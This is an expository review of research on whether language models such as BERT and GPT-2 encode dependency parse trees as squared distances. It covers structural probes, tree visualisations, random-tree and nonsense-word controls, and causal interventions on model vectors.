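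An attention weight shows where a head draws information from, but not what the head adds to the word's vector or whether later layers use it. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) intervened on four heads in the smallest GPT-2 model that usually link verbs to their subjects. In fragments such as "The woman by the window is", they forced these heads to attend only to "window". They compared the probabilities of a continuation that suits the woman ("amused") and one that suits the window ("dusty"). On their scale, 1 means the model behaves as if the woman were the only noun, and 0 means it behaves as if the window were.

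The average fell only from 0.94 to 0.72, so GPT-2 still mostly treated the woman as the subject. The four heads did not have a significantly larger effect than random sets of four heads on this measure, but they did on a second measure, which covered all possible next words. The model probably has other ways to get the same information. The experiment covered only 48 sentences and did not measure the positions of the words, so it cannot confirm or rule out copying.

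*Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (2024) also starts from heads that attend to a word's parent. It measures their effect on the model's output, which again leaves open what happens to the word's position in vector space.

The closest demonstration of copying comes from a small transformer trained on a symbolic reasoning task. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) reports that an attention head in the first layer copies information about each edge's starting node to the position of the node the edge leads to. After that layer, a linear probe could read both nodes from the second node's vector. But the input listed the edges explicitly, so the model did not have to parse anything. Also, the probe recovered the starting node's identity, whereas the local rule requires a copy of its position in space.

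No study seems to have shown a language model copying a parent's position to its dependents in ordinary text, so the local rule is a conjecture about how the arrangement arises. Two findings support it: a proof that the rule would work, and the existence of attention heads that could perform one of its steps.

This explanation is also incomplete for models that process text from left to right. In GPT-2, a word can attend only to earlier words, so "chef" has no access to "was". The model could instead place "was" relative to "chef", since the distance between them is the same either way. But "ran" comes after both "chef" and "who" and must be at distance 1 from each. This is possible only if those two words are already a suitable distance apart, and adding a random vector to the position of one would almost never give the right distance to the other.

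## How closely do the parse trees in language models match the ideal shape?

In 2019, Coenen and colleagues compared BERT-large's mapped word vectors with the ideal Pythagorean shape, first in pictures and then by measuring the distances between linked words. Later studies examined which links the probe fails to recover. The vectors roughly resemble the ideal shape, but linked words lie at unequal distances, and word order distorts the tree.

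### Drawing the trees in two dimensions

Coenen and colleagues made each picture in five steps:

1. They ran a sentence from the Penn Treebank through BERT-large and kept the word vectors from layer 16.
2. They multiplied each vector by the probe matrix B, which gave one point per word in 1,024 dimensions.
3. They flattened the points to two dimensions with principal component analysis. Two other methods, t-SNE and UMAP, gave pictures that were harder to interpret.
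4. They drew a line between every two linked words and coloured it by how far the distance between them departed from the tree distance.
5. They added a dotted line between any two unlinked words that lay far closer together than they should, going by their positions before the flattening.

For the sentence "The field has reserves of 21 million barrels", they compared their picture of BERT's points with three others made in the same way: the exact Pythagorean embedding of the same tree, a random branch embedding, and randomly placed points. They thought BERT's points clearly resembled the exact and random branch embeddings.

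How much such a picture can show depends on the tree. The exact embedding of eight words fills seven dimensions, so a flat picture drops five of them. For an ideal chain of n words, the direction with the r-th largest variance has a variance proportional to

1 / sin²(πr/2n)

For a chain of eight words, the top two directions hold 63% and 16% of the total variance, so a two-dimensional picture keeps 79% of it. For a star of eight words, six directions tie for the largest variance, and any two of them together hold only 33%. A two-dimensional picture therefore loses most of the variance in a tree with many branches.

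Even a picture of a chain distorts lengths and angles. Flattening an ideal eight-word chain turns it into a smooth arch with no right angles and shortens its links, all of length 1, to between 0.40 and 0.61. Readers can't tell from the drawn lines whether two words are the right distance apart, which is why the colours and dotted lines are useful.

The showcase sentence is almost the easiest case possible. In the Stanford scheme, a standard set of rules for dependency trees, its words form a single chain:

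The – field – has – reserves – of – barrels – million – 21

Only the full stop, which attaches to "has", creates a branch. The picture therefore says very little about branching.

The arch is also weak evidence about grammar. Six of the seven links in the parse tree join words that are next to each other in the sentence, and the seventh joins "of" to "barrels". A network that ignored grammar and placed each word at a right angle from the one before it would produce the same arch, with the last three words in the opposite order. The comparison with randomly placed points can't rule this out, because almost any orderly path looks different from a random scatter. A chain in word order would have been a better control.

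A reviewer of Coenen and colleagues' paper for the NeurIPS conference objected that the pictures covered only one or two sentences and asked how the idea applied to the whole corpus. The reviewer also pointed out that the theorem applies to one tree at a time, while the probe has to work for all sentences. The published paper's appendix has pictures of a few more sentences, but these don't answer the objection. The probe's high scores on the whole test set show that the resemblance extends well beyond the examples, but they don't measure how close the distances are to their ideal values.

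### Prepositions and pairs of nouns

In the companion note, PAIR describes two recurring patterns in the pictures. Prepositions lie unexpectedly close to words they relate to, with dotted lines joining "part" to "of", "same" to "as" and "sale" to "of". Linked nouns tend to be farther apart than they should be.

Both patterns could come from a mismatch between two ways of drawing the tree. In the Stanford scheme, which Hewitt and Manning used to train their probe, "of" depends on "part" in a phrase such as "part of the plan", and "plan" depends on "of". Universal Dependencies instead links "plan" directly to "part" and hangs "of" from "plan". The tree distances then differ:

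| Pair of words | Stanford | Universal Dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| part – of | 1 | 2 |
| of – plan | 1 | 1 |
| part – plan | 2 | 1 |

If a probe were trained on Stanford trees and checked against Universal Dependencies, "part" and "of" would seem too close together and "part" and "plan" too far apart, even if the vectors fitted the Stanford trees perfectly. These are the two patterns PAIR describes.

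There are signs that this happened. The dotted lines are meant for unlinked words, but "part" and "of" are unlinked only under Universal Dependencies. One relation that Coenen and colleagues measured, "compound: prt", also has a label from that scheme. But the labels in their attention experiment are Stanford ones, and they don't mention using two schemes. (If the showcase tree followed Universal Dependencies, "barrels" would have three links and the sentence would have one real branch.) So the mismatch is only a likely explanation, but it is a reason not to treat these two patterns as facts about BERT.

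### Links of unequal length

Coenen and colleagues also averaged the squared distance between linked words for each grammatical relation in a set of Penn Treebank sentences. In the ideal shape, every average would be 1. The measured averages ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5. Coenen and colleagues list verb particles (the "up" in "give up") and adverbial clauses near the low end, and fixed expressions, passive auxiliaries and parataxis (a loose link between two clauses) near the high end.

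Chance cannot explain differences this large, because random errors shrink when averaged over many links. In a 64-dimensional random branch embedding, a single link typically has an error of 18%, but the error in an average over a thousand links would be less than 1%.

Even the shortest average is above 1. Unrelated information in the word vectors could cause this. Suppose each mapped vector is its ideal position plus a random part with squared length 0.2, at right angles to everything else. The squared distance between any two words then grows by 0.4, whether they are linked or seven steps apart. Rescaling B can shrink all the distances by the same factor, but it can't subtract 0.4 from each. Training therefore tends to settle on a scale that leaves linked words too far apart and distant words too close. Adding a constant doesn't change the spanning tree, because the order of the distances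 stays the same. It also doesn't explain why some relations have longer links than others.

PAIR offers two possible explanations for those differences. Something other than syntax, such as the number of words between the linked pair, might affect the distances. Or BERT might represent a tree whose edges have different lengths, which would give each link a quantity that ordinary dependency grammar lacks. The theorem would still apply under the second explanation, since it also covers trees with weighted edges.

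*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024), a survey of how networks might represent relations between things, repeats the suggestion that the difference between two word vectors might encode their grammatical relation. Each relation could then have its own typical difference vector. There is no obvious reason for all these vectors to have the same length, so the suggestion is compatible with weighted edges.

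Weighted edges can't fully explain the mismatch, though. If squared distances add up exactly along every path, two unlinked words are always farther apart than any linked pair on the path between them. The minimum spanning tree then recovers every edge, however unequal the lengths are. A perfect weighted tree would therefore have a UUAS of 100%, but the probe misses 18% of the edges at this layer of BERT-large. For each missed edge, some of the distances must be in the wrong order.

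Measuring longer paths would be a more direct test. If one link has a squared length of 1.2 and the next has 2.5, a weighted tree requires a squared distance of 3.7 between the two end words. With the random parts from the example above, it would be 3.3, because each link's measurement includes the extra 0.4, while the distance between the ends includes it only once. Another test would compare links of the same relation that span different numbers of words. If distance depends only on the relation, "big" and "house" should be equally far apart in "big house" and "big old red house". Coenen and colleagues report neither comparison.

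### How word separation and depth affect the probe

Diego-Simón and colleagues later tested how word order affects whether the probe recovers a link, which is a coarser measure than the link's length. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, they used layer 16 of BERT-large and of two models that read from left to right, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. They trained structural and polar probes on 11,827 sentences from the English Web Treebank, a collection of web text with parses in Universal Dependencies, and tested them on 1,869 others.

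The probes were less accurate when the linked words were farther apart in the sentence or deeper in the tree. At depth 10, they did about as well as the models' raw vectors without any probe. How unexpected a word was in its context made little difference. Word separation and depth were also the most useful features for a classifier trained to predict which links the polar probe would find.

In ordinary text, long links differ from short ones in many ways, so the researchers also generated 80,000 artificial sentences in which they could vary one property at a time. They measured the link between a subject and its verb, and inserted adverbs to separate the two words without adding another noun, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". A separation of three words lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points. The tree distance between subject and verb is 1 however many adverbs come between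 them, so accuracy would not drop if the representation matched the tree exactly.

Separation also had a stronger effect than depth. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the deepest subject and verb, "fox" and "protects", are next to each other, while the shallowest, "mouse" and "moves", are the farthest apart. The probe did better on the deeper pairs because they were closer together. In sentences such as "The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves", each subject stays next to its verb as depth increases. Accuracy still declined in these sentences, but it was lowest in the middle and recovered somewhat towards the end.

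Even with a single prepositional phrase in the sentence, the polar probe produced more wrong parses than correct ones. In a sentence like "The mouse by the cat moves", it tended to link "moves" to both nouns. "Cat" should be at squared distance 2 from "moves", but its position next to the verb seems to reduce that distance. Each false edge in a spanning tree replaces a true one, here often the link between the preposition and its noun. The probe made more errors when both nouns were singular or both plural, and when the verb had the wrong form for its subject. The problem was milder in BERT-large, which can use the words on both sides of a position.

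This trouble with prepositions arose in probes trained and tested on the same scheme, so a mismatch of schemes can't explain it. Some of what PAIR saw in the 2019 pictures may therefore be real.

It is less clear whether the distortion is in the models or in the probe. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* points out that most links in the training text join adjacent words, which could make B rely on adjacency. It also suggests that the models may encode syntax along a curved surface that no linear map can flatten without distortion, or may get some of the syntax wrong. Chen and colleagues' hyperbolic probe does better on links that span many words, which suggests that the vectors contain some of the missing structure in a form that a linear map and squared distance do not fully recover.

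### Which grammatical relations survive

Vigneaux and colleagues asked why the probe recovers some relations so much better than others. For each of 42 relations in the Stanford trees of the Penn Treebank, they calculated the share of true links that structural probes recovered from BERT-base and four newer models. They call this share the undirected attachment score by label (UASL). The average UASL over all relations, weighted by how common each relation is, equals the ordinary UUAS.

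Fixed expressions such as "up to" scored highest, along with passive auxiliaries and the "there" of "there is". Adjectives and forms of "be" scored somewhat lower, followed by relative clauses and coordinated words. Adverbial clauses came last, just behind parataxis. A relation's frequency did not explain its score. The treebank's development section has 293 links to adverbial clauses and 286 to passive auxiliaries, yet the two relations are at opposite ends of the ranking.

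The researchers then fitted a linear regression, which predicts a relation's score by adding up the effects of several properties. For BERT-base, it gave

UASL ≈ 1.045 − 0.252 × (mean log separation) + 0.163 × (spread of log separation) − 0.082 × (head diversity)

Separation is how many positions apart the two words are, so adjacent words have a separation of 1. Spread is the standard deviation of the logarithm of separation. If the logarithms are natural, as in the study's formula for how recovery decays with distance, a relation whose words are always four positions apart would score about 35 percentage points lower than one with the same head diversity whose words are always adjacent.

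Head diversity measures how varied the words are on which the dependents depend, which linguists call heads. Ordinary entropy, a standard measure of variety, would treat "car" and "truck" as being as different as "car" and "think". The researchers used a version that takes similarity into account:

− Σₓ p(x) log₂ Σᵧ Z(x, y) p(y)

Here p(x) is the share of a relation's heads that are the word x, and Z(x, y) is the similarity between two words, from 0 to 1, calculated from separate word vectors. If all the heads had the same meaning, the inner sum would be 1 and the diversity would be 0. Each additional unit of diversity among the heads lowers the predicted score by about 8 points. The diversity of the dependent words had no comparable effect.

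Mean separation, head diversity and spread together account for 74% of the variation between relations in BERT-base, and the first two alone account for 69%. In the other models, all three together account for between 61% and 75%, and each effect has the same sign as in BERT-base, although the effect of spread is not statistically significant in ModernBERT. These results strongly support the idea that word order affects the recovered trees, but the regression uses only 42 relations from English newspaper text and can't establish causation.

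This pattern also depends on the model using word order. In the model trained on shuffled sentences, the effect of mean separation fell from −0.252 to −0.002, and the formula accounted for only 20% of the variation. Fixed expressions and passive auxiliaries dropped from the top of the ranking to near the bottom. Vigneaux and colleagues suggest that a model may learn such relations partly by memorising short sequences of words, so the relations' high scores could be weaker evidence of abstract syntax than they seem.

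Word separation affects recovery more for some relations than for others, so grammar still makes a difference when two links span the same number of words. Recovery falls steadily with distance for negation, auxiliaries and forms of "be". It hardly falls for clauses that are the object of a verb, as in "I think he needs cookies", although these links span some of the longest distances in the corpus. This is possibly because relatively few verbs, such as "say" and "think", take such clauses, which would keep head diversity low. When the researchers grouped relations by how recovery changed with distance, one large group consisted mostly of function words attached to nouns, and another mostly of relations headed by verbs.

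### The two rankings disagree

One would expect the probe to miss long links most often, since a long link is easier for a false one to beat. The 2019 lengths and the 2026 scores mostly show the opposite:

| Relation | Average squared length in BERT-large (2019) | Recovery in BERT-base (2026) | Words apart in 90% of cases, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expression | about 2.5 | among the best | 1 |
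| Passive auxiliary | about 2.5 | among the best | 2 |
| Parataxis | about 2.5 | second worst of those discussed | 17 |
| Adverbial clause | about 1.2 | worst | 17 |

Only parataxis fits the expectation. The 2019 ranking is also hard to reconcile with PAIR's suggestion that how far apart words are in a sentence might explain the lengths, because the words in fixed expressions are almost always adjacent and adverbial clauses are often far from the main verb.

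Long links can still be easy to recover. A passive auxiliary such as "was" in "was sold" usually has no dependents, so it is a leaf of the parse tree. The spanning tree must connect every word, so it links "was" to "sold" if "sold" is the nearest word, even at a squared distance of 2.5. In a ten-word sentence, "sold" only has to be closer to "was" than the eight other words are.

The link to an adverbial clause has more alternatives. In "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven", an example from Vigneaux and colleagues, this link joins "burned" to "forgot". Cutting it splits the sentence into parts of three and seven words, which the spanning tree could join through any of 21 pairs of words, including the neighbours "burned" and "because".

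This explains how links to passive auxiliaries could be both long and easy to recover, but it explains adverbial clauses less well. Unlinked words should be at least 2 apart in squared distance. If "burned" and "forgot" were typically only about 1.2 apart, closer than the words in almost any other relation, their link should be shorter than most of the 20 alternatives.

Differences in method don't obviously explain the discrepancy. The 2019 measurements come from BERT-large and the 2026 ones from BERT-base, but the later results were similar across five quite different models. A mismatch between Stanford trees and Universal Dependencies wouldn't explain it either, because both schemes normally link an adverbial clause to the main verb and a passive auxiliary to its participle. It also wouldn't be enough to suppose that Coenen and colleagues printed their ranking upside down. Reversing it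 would fix three of the four relations in the table, but it would make parataxis one of the shortest links, and verb particles, which are nearly always next to their verbs, one of the longest.

The same 2019 paper gives another hint that BERT has difficulty with adverbial clauses. A classifier trained on attention weights to name the relation between two linked words identified 50% of passive auxiliaries but only 8% of adverbial clauses. That test concerned labels rather than distances, so it doesn't settle the matter, and the chart or its description may still contain an error. Until someone measures length and recovery with the same probe on the same sentences, the 2019 measurements are better evidence that link lengths vary than of which relations have the longest links.

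## Does the theorem explain the probe's success or only make it possible?

There are 2,357,947,691 ways to link the eleven words of the chef sentence into a tree, and every such tree has a Pythagorean embedding. The theorem applies equally to the absurd parses and the correct one, so it can't fully explain why BERT's vectors fit the correct one. We would learn nothing about BERT from even a perfect fit to a single sentence.

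### Any sentence fits any tree

At one layer of BERT-large, the chef sentence has eleven word vectors, each with 1,024 dimensions. If we subtract the vector for "was" from the other ten, the ten differences are almost certain to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. As points, the eleven vectors are then *affinely independent*, as three points are when they do not lie on one line.

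A linear map can send linearly independent vectors anywhere. So we can pick any of the two billion trees, write down its Pythagorean embedding with "was" at the origin, and choose B to send each word's difference vector to that word's position in the embedding. All 55 squared distances then equal the tree distances. The same construction works for vectors from an untrained network or a random number generator, and for a tree that links "The" directly to "food".

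The theorem is needed in this argument because it supplies the points to which B sends the words. Under plain distance, no such points exist for a branching tree, so no B can exactly fit even one sentence that has one. But the only property of BERT that the argument uses is that its vectors are independent.

For every sentence, there is trivially a B that fits its tree. Hewitt and Manning used one B for all sentences, so they tested the much stronger claim that a single B fits every tree, which could easily be false.

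### How many sentences one matrix can fit

Distances depend on B only through the matrix A = BᵀB. For vectors of length 1,024, A is a symmetric matrix with 1,024 × 1,025 / 2 = 524,800 free entries. A 24-word sentence has 24 × 23 / 2 = 276 pairs of words, and each pair's tree distance gives one equation in those entries. If the equations are independent, about 1,900 sentences of this length are enough to determine all the entries.

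A probe with 64 rows has less freedom. Its B has 65,536 entries, but rotating the 64 output dimensions leaves all distances unchanged, which removes 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 degrees of freedom.

| | Square B | B with 64 rows |
|---|---|---|
| Free entries | 524,800 | 63,520 |
| 24-word sentences that use them up | 1,901 | 230 |
| Distances per free entry in 40,000 such sentences | 21 | 174 |

Hewitt and Manning trained on some 40,000 sentences, so B could not have fitted them all if their trees had been arbitrary.

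This count is only a rough guide. Real sentences repeat the same patterns, such as an article linked to the noun after it, so many of the equations overlap and B can satisfy more of them than the count suggests. But A must also be positive semidefinite, which can make an exact fit impossible even when there are fewer equations than free entries.

Independence guarantees much less. Each 24-word sentence contributes 23 differences, so the differences from 44 sentences can all be linearly independent. If they are, B can map each one to the vector its tree requires and fit any 44 trees exactly, even with only 23 rows. Between 44 and 1,901 sentences, we can't tell by counting whether an exact fit exists. The counting argument also applies only to exact fits, whereas the probe's scores require only that the distances come in roughly the right order.

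Results on sentences outside the training data support a safer argument. B is fixed after training, yet the probe recovers 82.5% of the edges in the test section from layer 15 of BERT-large. This is possible only if the vectors of new sentences relate to their trees in the same way as those of the training sentences. The probe's success on unseen sentences therefore reflects a property of the vectors, though not necessarily a grammatical one, since the untrained random network reached 59.8% on the same test, mostly by linking adjacent words.

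### Training the probe on random trees

Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, tested directly whether a structural probe memorises trees. They gave each sentence in the English Web Treebank a randomly generated tree and trained probes on BERT-large to match it. They scored these probes on the training sentences, because random trees follow no rule that could carry over to new sentences. They scored the probes for real parse trees on held-out sentences, which is a harder test.

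They compared three kinds of probe. The standard probe learns an unrestricted B. Their *orthogonal probe* first rotates the space and then stretches or shrinks each coordinate separately. It can produce the same distances as the standard probe, because any matrix amounts to a rotation, a stretch and a second rotation, and the second rotation does not affect distances. The simplest probe only stretches the coordinates and has just 1,024 adjustable numbers. These are the best correlations across layers:

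| Target | Standard | Orthogonal | Stretching only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parse-tree distance | 0.843 | 0.842 | 0.513 |
| Random-tree distance | 0.242 | 0.220 | 0.149 |
| Parse-tree depth | 0.856 | 0.858 | 0.459 |
| Random-tree depth | 0.206 | 0.136 | 0.008 |

The standard probe matched random trees much worse than real ones, even though it had trained on the same random trees it was tested on. Memorisation therefore can't account for the 0.843.

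Even 0.242 is probably an overestimate of how much the probe memorised. If the correlation for each word includes the word's distance to itself, one value always matches, because it is zero in both lists. Predictions with no information would then score about 3/(n + 1) on a sentence of n words, which averages about 0.15 over lengths from 5 to 50. The stretching-only probe, which has far too few parameters to memorise thousands of trees, also scored about 0.15 on random distances. Depths include no value that always matches, and on random depths the same probe scored almost zero. Limisiewicz and Mareček suggest instead that the distance probes learn general properties of trees, for example that two words linked to the same third word are 2 apart.

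However, one weakness of the experiment is that training may have ended before B had memorised as much as it could. Limisiewicz and Mareček lowered the learning rate and eventually stopped training when the error on separate validation sentences no longer improved, but memorising random trees cannot reduce that error.

The depth results suggest that the probe memorised less than it could have. At 20 words each, the 12,543 training sentences would have about 250,000 random depths, less than half the number of free entries in A. By that count alone, an exact fit would be possible, but the correlation was only 0.206. So the experiment shows that the usual training procedure memorises little, but it doesn't show that B is unable to memorise more.

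Limisiewicz and Mareček also tried two other non-random structures. One was the order of the words in the sentence, which is a chain. The other was the hierarchy in WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings from general to specific, so that "dog" comes under "animal". The orthogonal probe reached correlations of 0.979 for word-order distances and 0.803 for WordNet distances. At layers 6 and 16, it used entirely different directions for WordNet and parse trees.

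The theorem applies equally to parse trees, word order, the WordNet hierarchy and random trees. BERT's vectors fit the first three well and random trees badly, and the theorem doesn't explain the difference.

### Recovering edges does not require the ideal shape

Even without memorisation, a high score does not prove that the vectors are close to a Pythagorean embedding. The parser-style probe of Hall Maudslay and colleagues, trained with the perceptron loss, only has to tell "near" pairs of words from "far" ones, yet it recovered more edges than the structural probe in most languages.

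The resulting shape can be very different from the ideal one. Suppose the squared distance is 1.9 between every linked pair of words and 2 between every other pair. This is possible for any tree of up to 400 nodes, and the minimum spanning tree recovers every edge, for a UUAS of 100%. But the squared distance between "store" and "food" would be 2 instead of 7, and all the words would be almost equally far from one another.

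The distance correlation is a better test of the shape because it includes the longer distances, but it is still a loose one. When Limisiewicz and Mareček added a penalty that pushed the orthogonal probe to use fewer dimensions, it reached a correlation of 0.784 with 21 dimensions and 0.746 with 14, although an exact embedding of a 24-word sentence needs 23.

Depth correlations say even less about the shape. A single dimension was enough for 0.822, since one number per word can grow with depth.

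The parser-style result also raises the question of how much of the shape comes from the probe. A reviewer objected that a loss based on spanning trees makes it impossible to tell whether the probe found trees on its own. Hall Maudslay and colleagues replied that the structural probe learns from the same trees, rewritten as tables of distances. Depending on the loss, the same BERT vectors yield a matrix that is better at edges or one that is better at distances. Training on squared distance selects the matrix whose output looks most Pythagorean, so some of the resemblance to the ideal shape comes from the probe.

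### Does the probe read grammar or word meaning?

Many links in a sentence are easy to guess from what the words mean. Someone given "chef", "ran", "store" and "food" in a jumbled list could work out a few of the links in the chef sentence. A probe could do the same if the word vectors encode which words tend to go together.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, removed most of these clues from the test sentences of the English Web Treebank by replacing ordinary nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words wherever they had one of the same grammatical type. The invented words look like English and take English endings, as in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". The parse trees stay the same, so a probe that relied only on grammar should do equally well on both versions.

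A structural probe and a parser-style probe were trained on ordinary sentences and tested on nonsense sentences, using word vectors from the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. The parser-style probe lost an average of 15.4 UUAS points on the nonsense sentences. With BERT, it still scored 20.4 points higher than with a baseline that had only fixed word vectors and word positions.

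The structural probe was scored by distance correlation and compared with two baselines that ignore the words. The "path" baseline links each word to the next. The "majority" baseline builds a tree from the links between word positions that were most common in training sentences of the same length. On ordinary sentences, BERT led the majority baseline by only 0.078. On nonsense sentences, BERT's lead shrank to 0.037, RoBERTa's fell from 0.074 to 0.017, and GPT-2 scored 0.580, just below the path baseline's 0.584.

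So both probes rely partly on word meaning, but it is hard to say how much. The invented words are unfamiliar to the models as well as the probes, so the models themselves may parse such sentences less well. B had also trained only on ordinary sentences, so it might miss structure that the vectors still contain. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell wanted to train on nonsense sentences too, but they did not have enough invented words. They say they draw no conclusion about what BERT knows.

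They also warn that the probe's target is a much simplified version of syntax. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees, ignoring the direction and type of each link. With directions and the 36 relation types of Universal Dependencies, there are more than a billion. Some of the 125 are far more common than others, which makes it easier to guess well.

Unlike the random-tree and parser-style experiments, the nonsense-word test provides no evidence about the geometry. A model could work out from word meaning, rather than syntax, that "chef" is the subject of "was" and still place the two words at exactly the right distance for a Pythagorean embedding.

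### Three meanings of "explain"

Coenen and colleagues were cautious about their theorem. They offered mathematical arguments that "may explain the particular form" of the parse trees in BERT. Whether the arguments do so depends on which of three questions one has in mind:

- Why can a squared-distance probe match tree distances exactly?
- Why do BERT's vectors come close to doing so under a single B?
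- Why did learning to predict words produce such vectors?

The theorem fully explains why an exact match is possible, even for many sentences at once. The probe only compares words within the same sentence, so all sentences can share the same dimensions. A language model could in principle place the words of every sentence in a Pythagorean embedding of its parse tree, using the same 64 dimensions for all sentences of up to 65 words. A probe on this model would have no error, which would be impossible if the probe used plain distance instead of squared distance.

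The theorem does not explain why BERT-large's vectors come close to a Pythagorean embedding of the parse tree, because trees have such embeddings whichever model produces the vectors. The theorem holds equally for the untrained random network and ELMo's spelling-based layer, which score badly. An explanation of BERT's score would have to describe what BERT does to its vectors that these models do not.

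The theorem supports a conditional explanation. If BERT's vectors are nearly Pythagorean, then squared distance should fit them better than plain distance. But showing that the vectors are nearly Pythagorean requires evidence from BERT itself.

The theorem does not explain why training produced these vectors, because it does not involve word prediction, gradient descent or layers. The random branch embedding suggests that the arrangement is easy to reach, but this does not show that it is useful for predicting words. A reviewer of Coenen and colleagues' paper praised the mathematics but asked for more rigour in the conclusions that follow the theorem.

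### Do models use these distances?

We could more easily explain why training produces tree-like distances if models used those distances to predict words. High probe scores cannot show that they do, since a model might encode a tree that its later layers don't use. Researchers have therefore changed the vectors inside a model and observed the effects.

Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, used sentences with two possible parses, such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling." The missing word is "were" if the woman saw both the boy and the dog, and "was" if "the dog" begins a new clause. They ran each sentence through BERT-large up to a certain layer. Then they kept the probe fixed and used gradient descent to change the word vectors until the probe's predicted distances matched one of the parses. They fed the changed vectors into the remaining layers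 and recorded BERT's prediction for the missing word.

As expected, changing vectors at layers 6 to 14 to fit the "were" parse significantly raised the probability of plural verbs with the most effective probe tested. Results were similar for a second set of sentences, such as "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran", where one parse calls for a noun or pronoun like "she" and the other for an adverb like "immediately".

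This is the best evidence so far that BERT's predictions depend on something like tree distance. It is weaker evidence for squared distance under a linear map, because the ordinary linear probe had an effect but probes with two or three non-linear layers worked better. Changing the vectors may also have affected information other than syntax. In a joint analysis of BERT-large's layer 16, Limisiewicz and Mareček found that their probe used 126 dimensions for parse-tree distance and also used 23 of these for distance in word order.

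Changes guided by the depth probe had no consistent effect, even though that probe predicted depth well. In a Pythagorean embedding with the root at the origin, a word's depth equals its squared distance from the origin, so one might expect changes guided by either the depth probe or the distance probe to work. BERT may use the distances between words without using how far each word is from the origin.

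Tucker and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of BERT further trained to answer questions. They asked it who had the telescope in "The girl saw the boy with the telescope". The probes recovered parse trees from this model too, and they read the intended trees from the changed vectors, but the model's answers did not shift consistently. Tucker and colleagues say this suggests, but does not prove, that the model does not use the syntax it encodes. A model can therefore contain tree-like distances that do not visibly affect its task.

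*Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues, 2022) studies GPT-2, which cannot revise the vectors of earlier words. In "Even though the band left the party went on", "the party" at first seems to be what the band left, and the structural probe links "party" to "left". GPT-2 then places "went" closer to "party" than "left" is, so the spanning tree drops the old link even though no earlier vector changes.

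They then built probes that parse a sentence word by word. These probes keep a stack, a list of partial trees still waiting for links, and decide at each step whether to link the top two words or go on to the next word. One version used the squared-distance probe's geometry for this decision, making a link less likely the farther apart the two words were. Another gave the two word vectors to a small neural network, with no assumption about distance.

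The probe without the distance assumption parsed better, and Eisape and colleagues concluded that syntax in GPT-2 may be "stack-based but not necessarily geometry-based". A more flexible probe would be expected to parse better anyway, so this result does not rule out the geometry. They also report using their probes to change GPT-2's internal representations and steer its behaviour. This suggests that GPT-2 uses information about partial parses, but steering it with a probe that does not measure distance would not show that the information is encoded as distances.

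In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) object that the probe used by Eisape and colleagues assumes a specific mechanism that the model is unlikely to contain. They used *sparse autoencoders* instead, which are small networks that break a layer's activity into thousands of features. In Pythia-70m, a small language model, they estimated how much switching off each feature would change the predicted continuation of an ambiguous sentence, then inspected the most influential features by hand.

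Many of these features were syntactic, such as one that was active at the ends of subordinate clauses and another that was active on the subjects of embedded clauses. Others simply detected a particular word, such as "the". A model could predict the next word from a collection of features like these without comparing distances between words.

However, Hanna and Mueller say that the set of features they selected is missing important ones. They measured how well the set reproduced the full model's preference on a scale where 1 is ideal, and it scored 0.20 for one type of sentence and 3.48 for another. Some of the syntactic features might be another description of the directions that a structural probe uses, but Hanna and Mueller did not test this.

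The newest evidence covers many more models. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) applied squared-distance probes with 64 rows to 13 models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. It used questions such as these:

- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

In all three questions, the subject of the second verb ("him" or "he") is 1 step from that verb in the parse tree. Yet in every model, the probe put the two words closer together in the "think" question than in the "see" question, and farther apart in the "expect" question. The differences were modest, roughly 0.1 to 0.3, but they held at most layers. Word order explains the extra distance in "him to eat" but not the shorter distance in "he ate", since the two words are also adjacent in "him eat". The vectors therefore depart systematically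 from the ideal shape. One possible explanation, offered in the study, is a unit of clause structure called a phase, which dependency trees leave out.

To test for cause and effect, the researchers used *activation patching*. They ran the "expect" question through a model, replaced the vector for "expect" in an early layer with the vector for "think" from the other question, and measured the probe distances in later layers. They predicted that "what" and "him" would move apart while "him" and "eat" moved together, and that the reverse swap would do the opposite.

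All four predicted shifts appeared in 8 of the 13 models, and at least one direction of the swap worked as predicted in 11 models. Replacing a verb with another of the same type produced no consistent pattern. In some models, a distance changed in the opposite direction from the prediction, and the study has no general explanation for these exceptions.

The experiment shows that in most of these models, the distances between later words depend on what kind of verb came earlier. The word order did not change, so the distances reflect more than word order. The researchers measured how the patch changed the distances, but they did not test whether the distances affect the models' predictions. Tucker and colleagues tested that link in BERT, but nobody appears to have tested it in these 13 models by changing the squared distances themselves.
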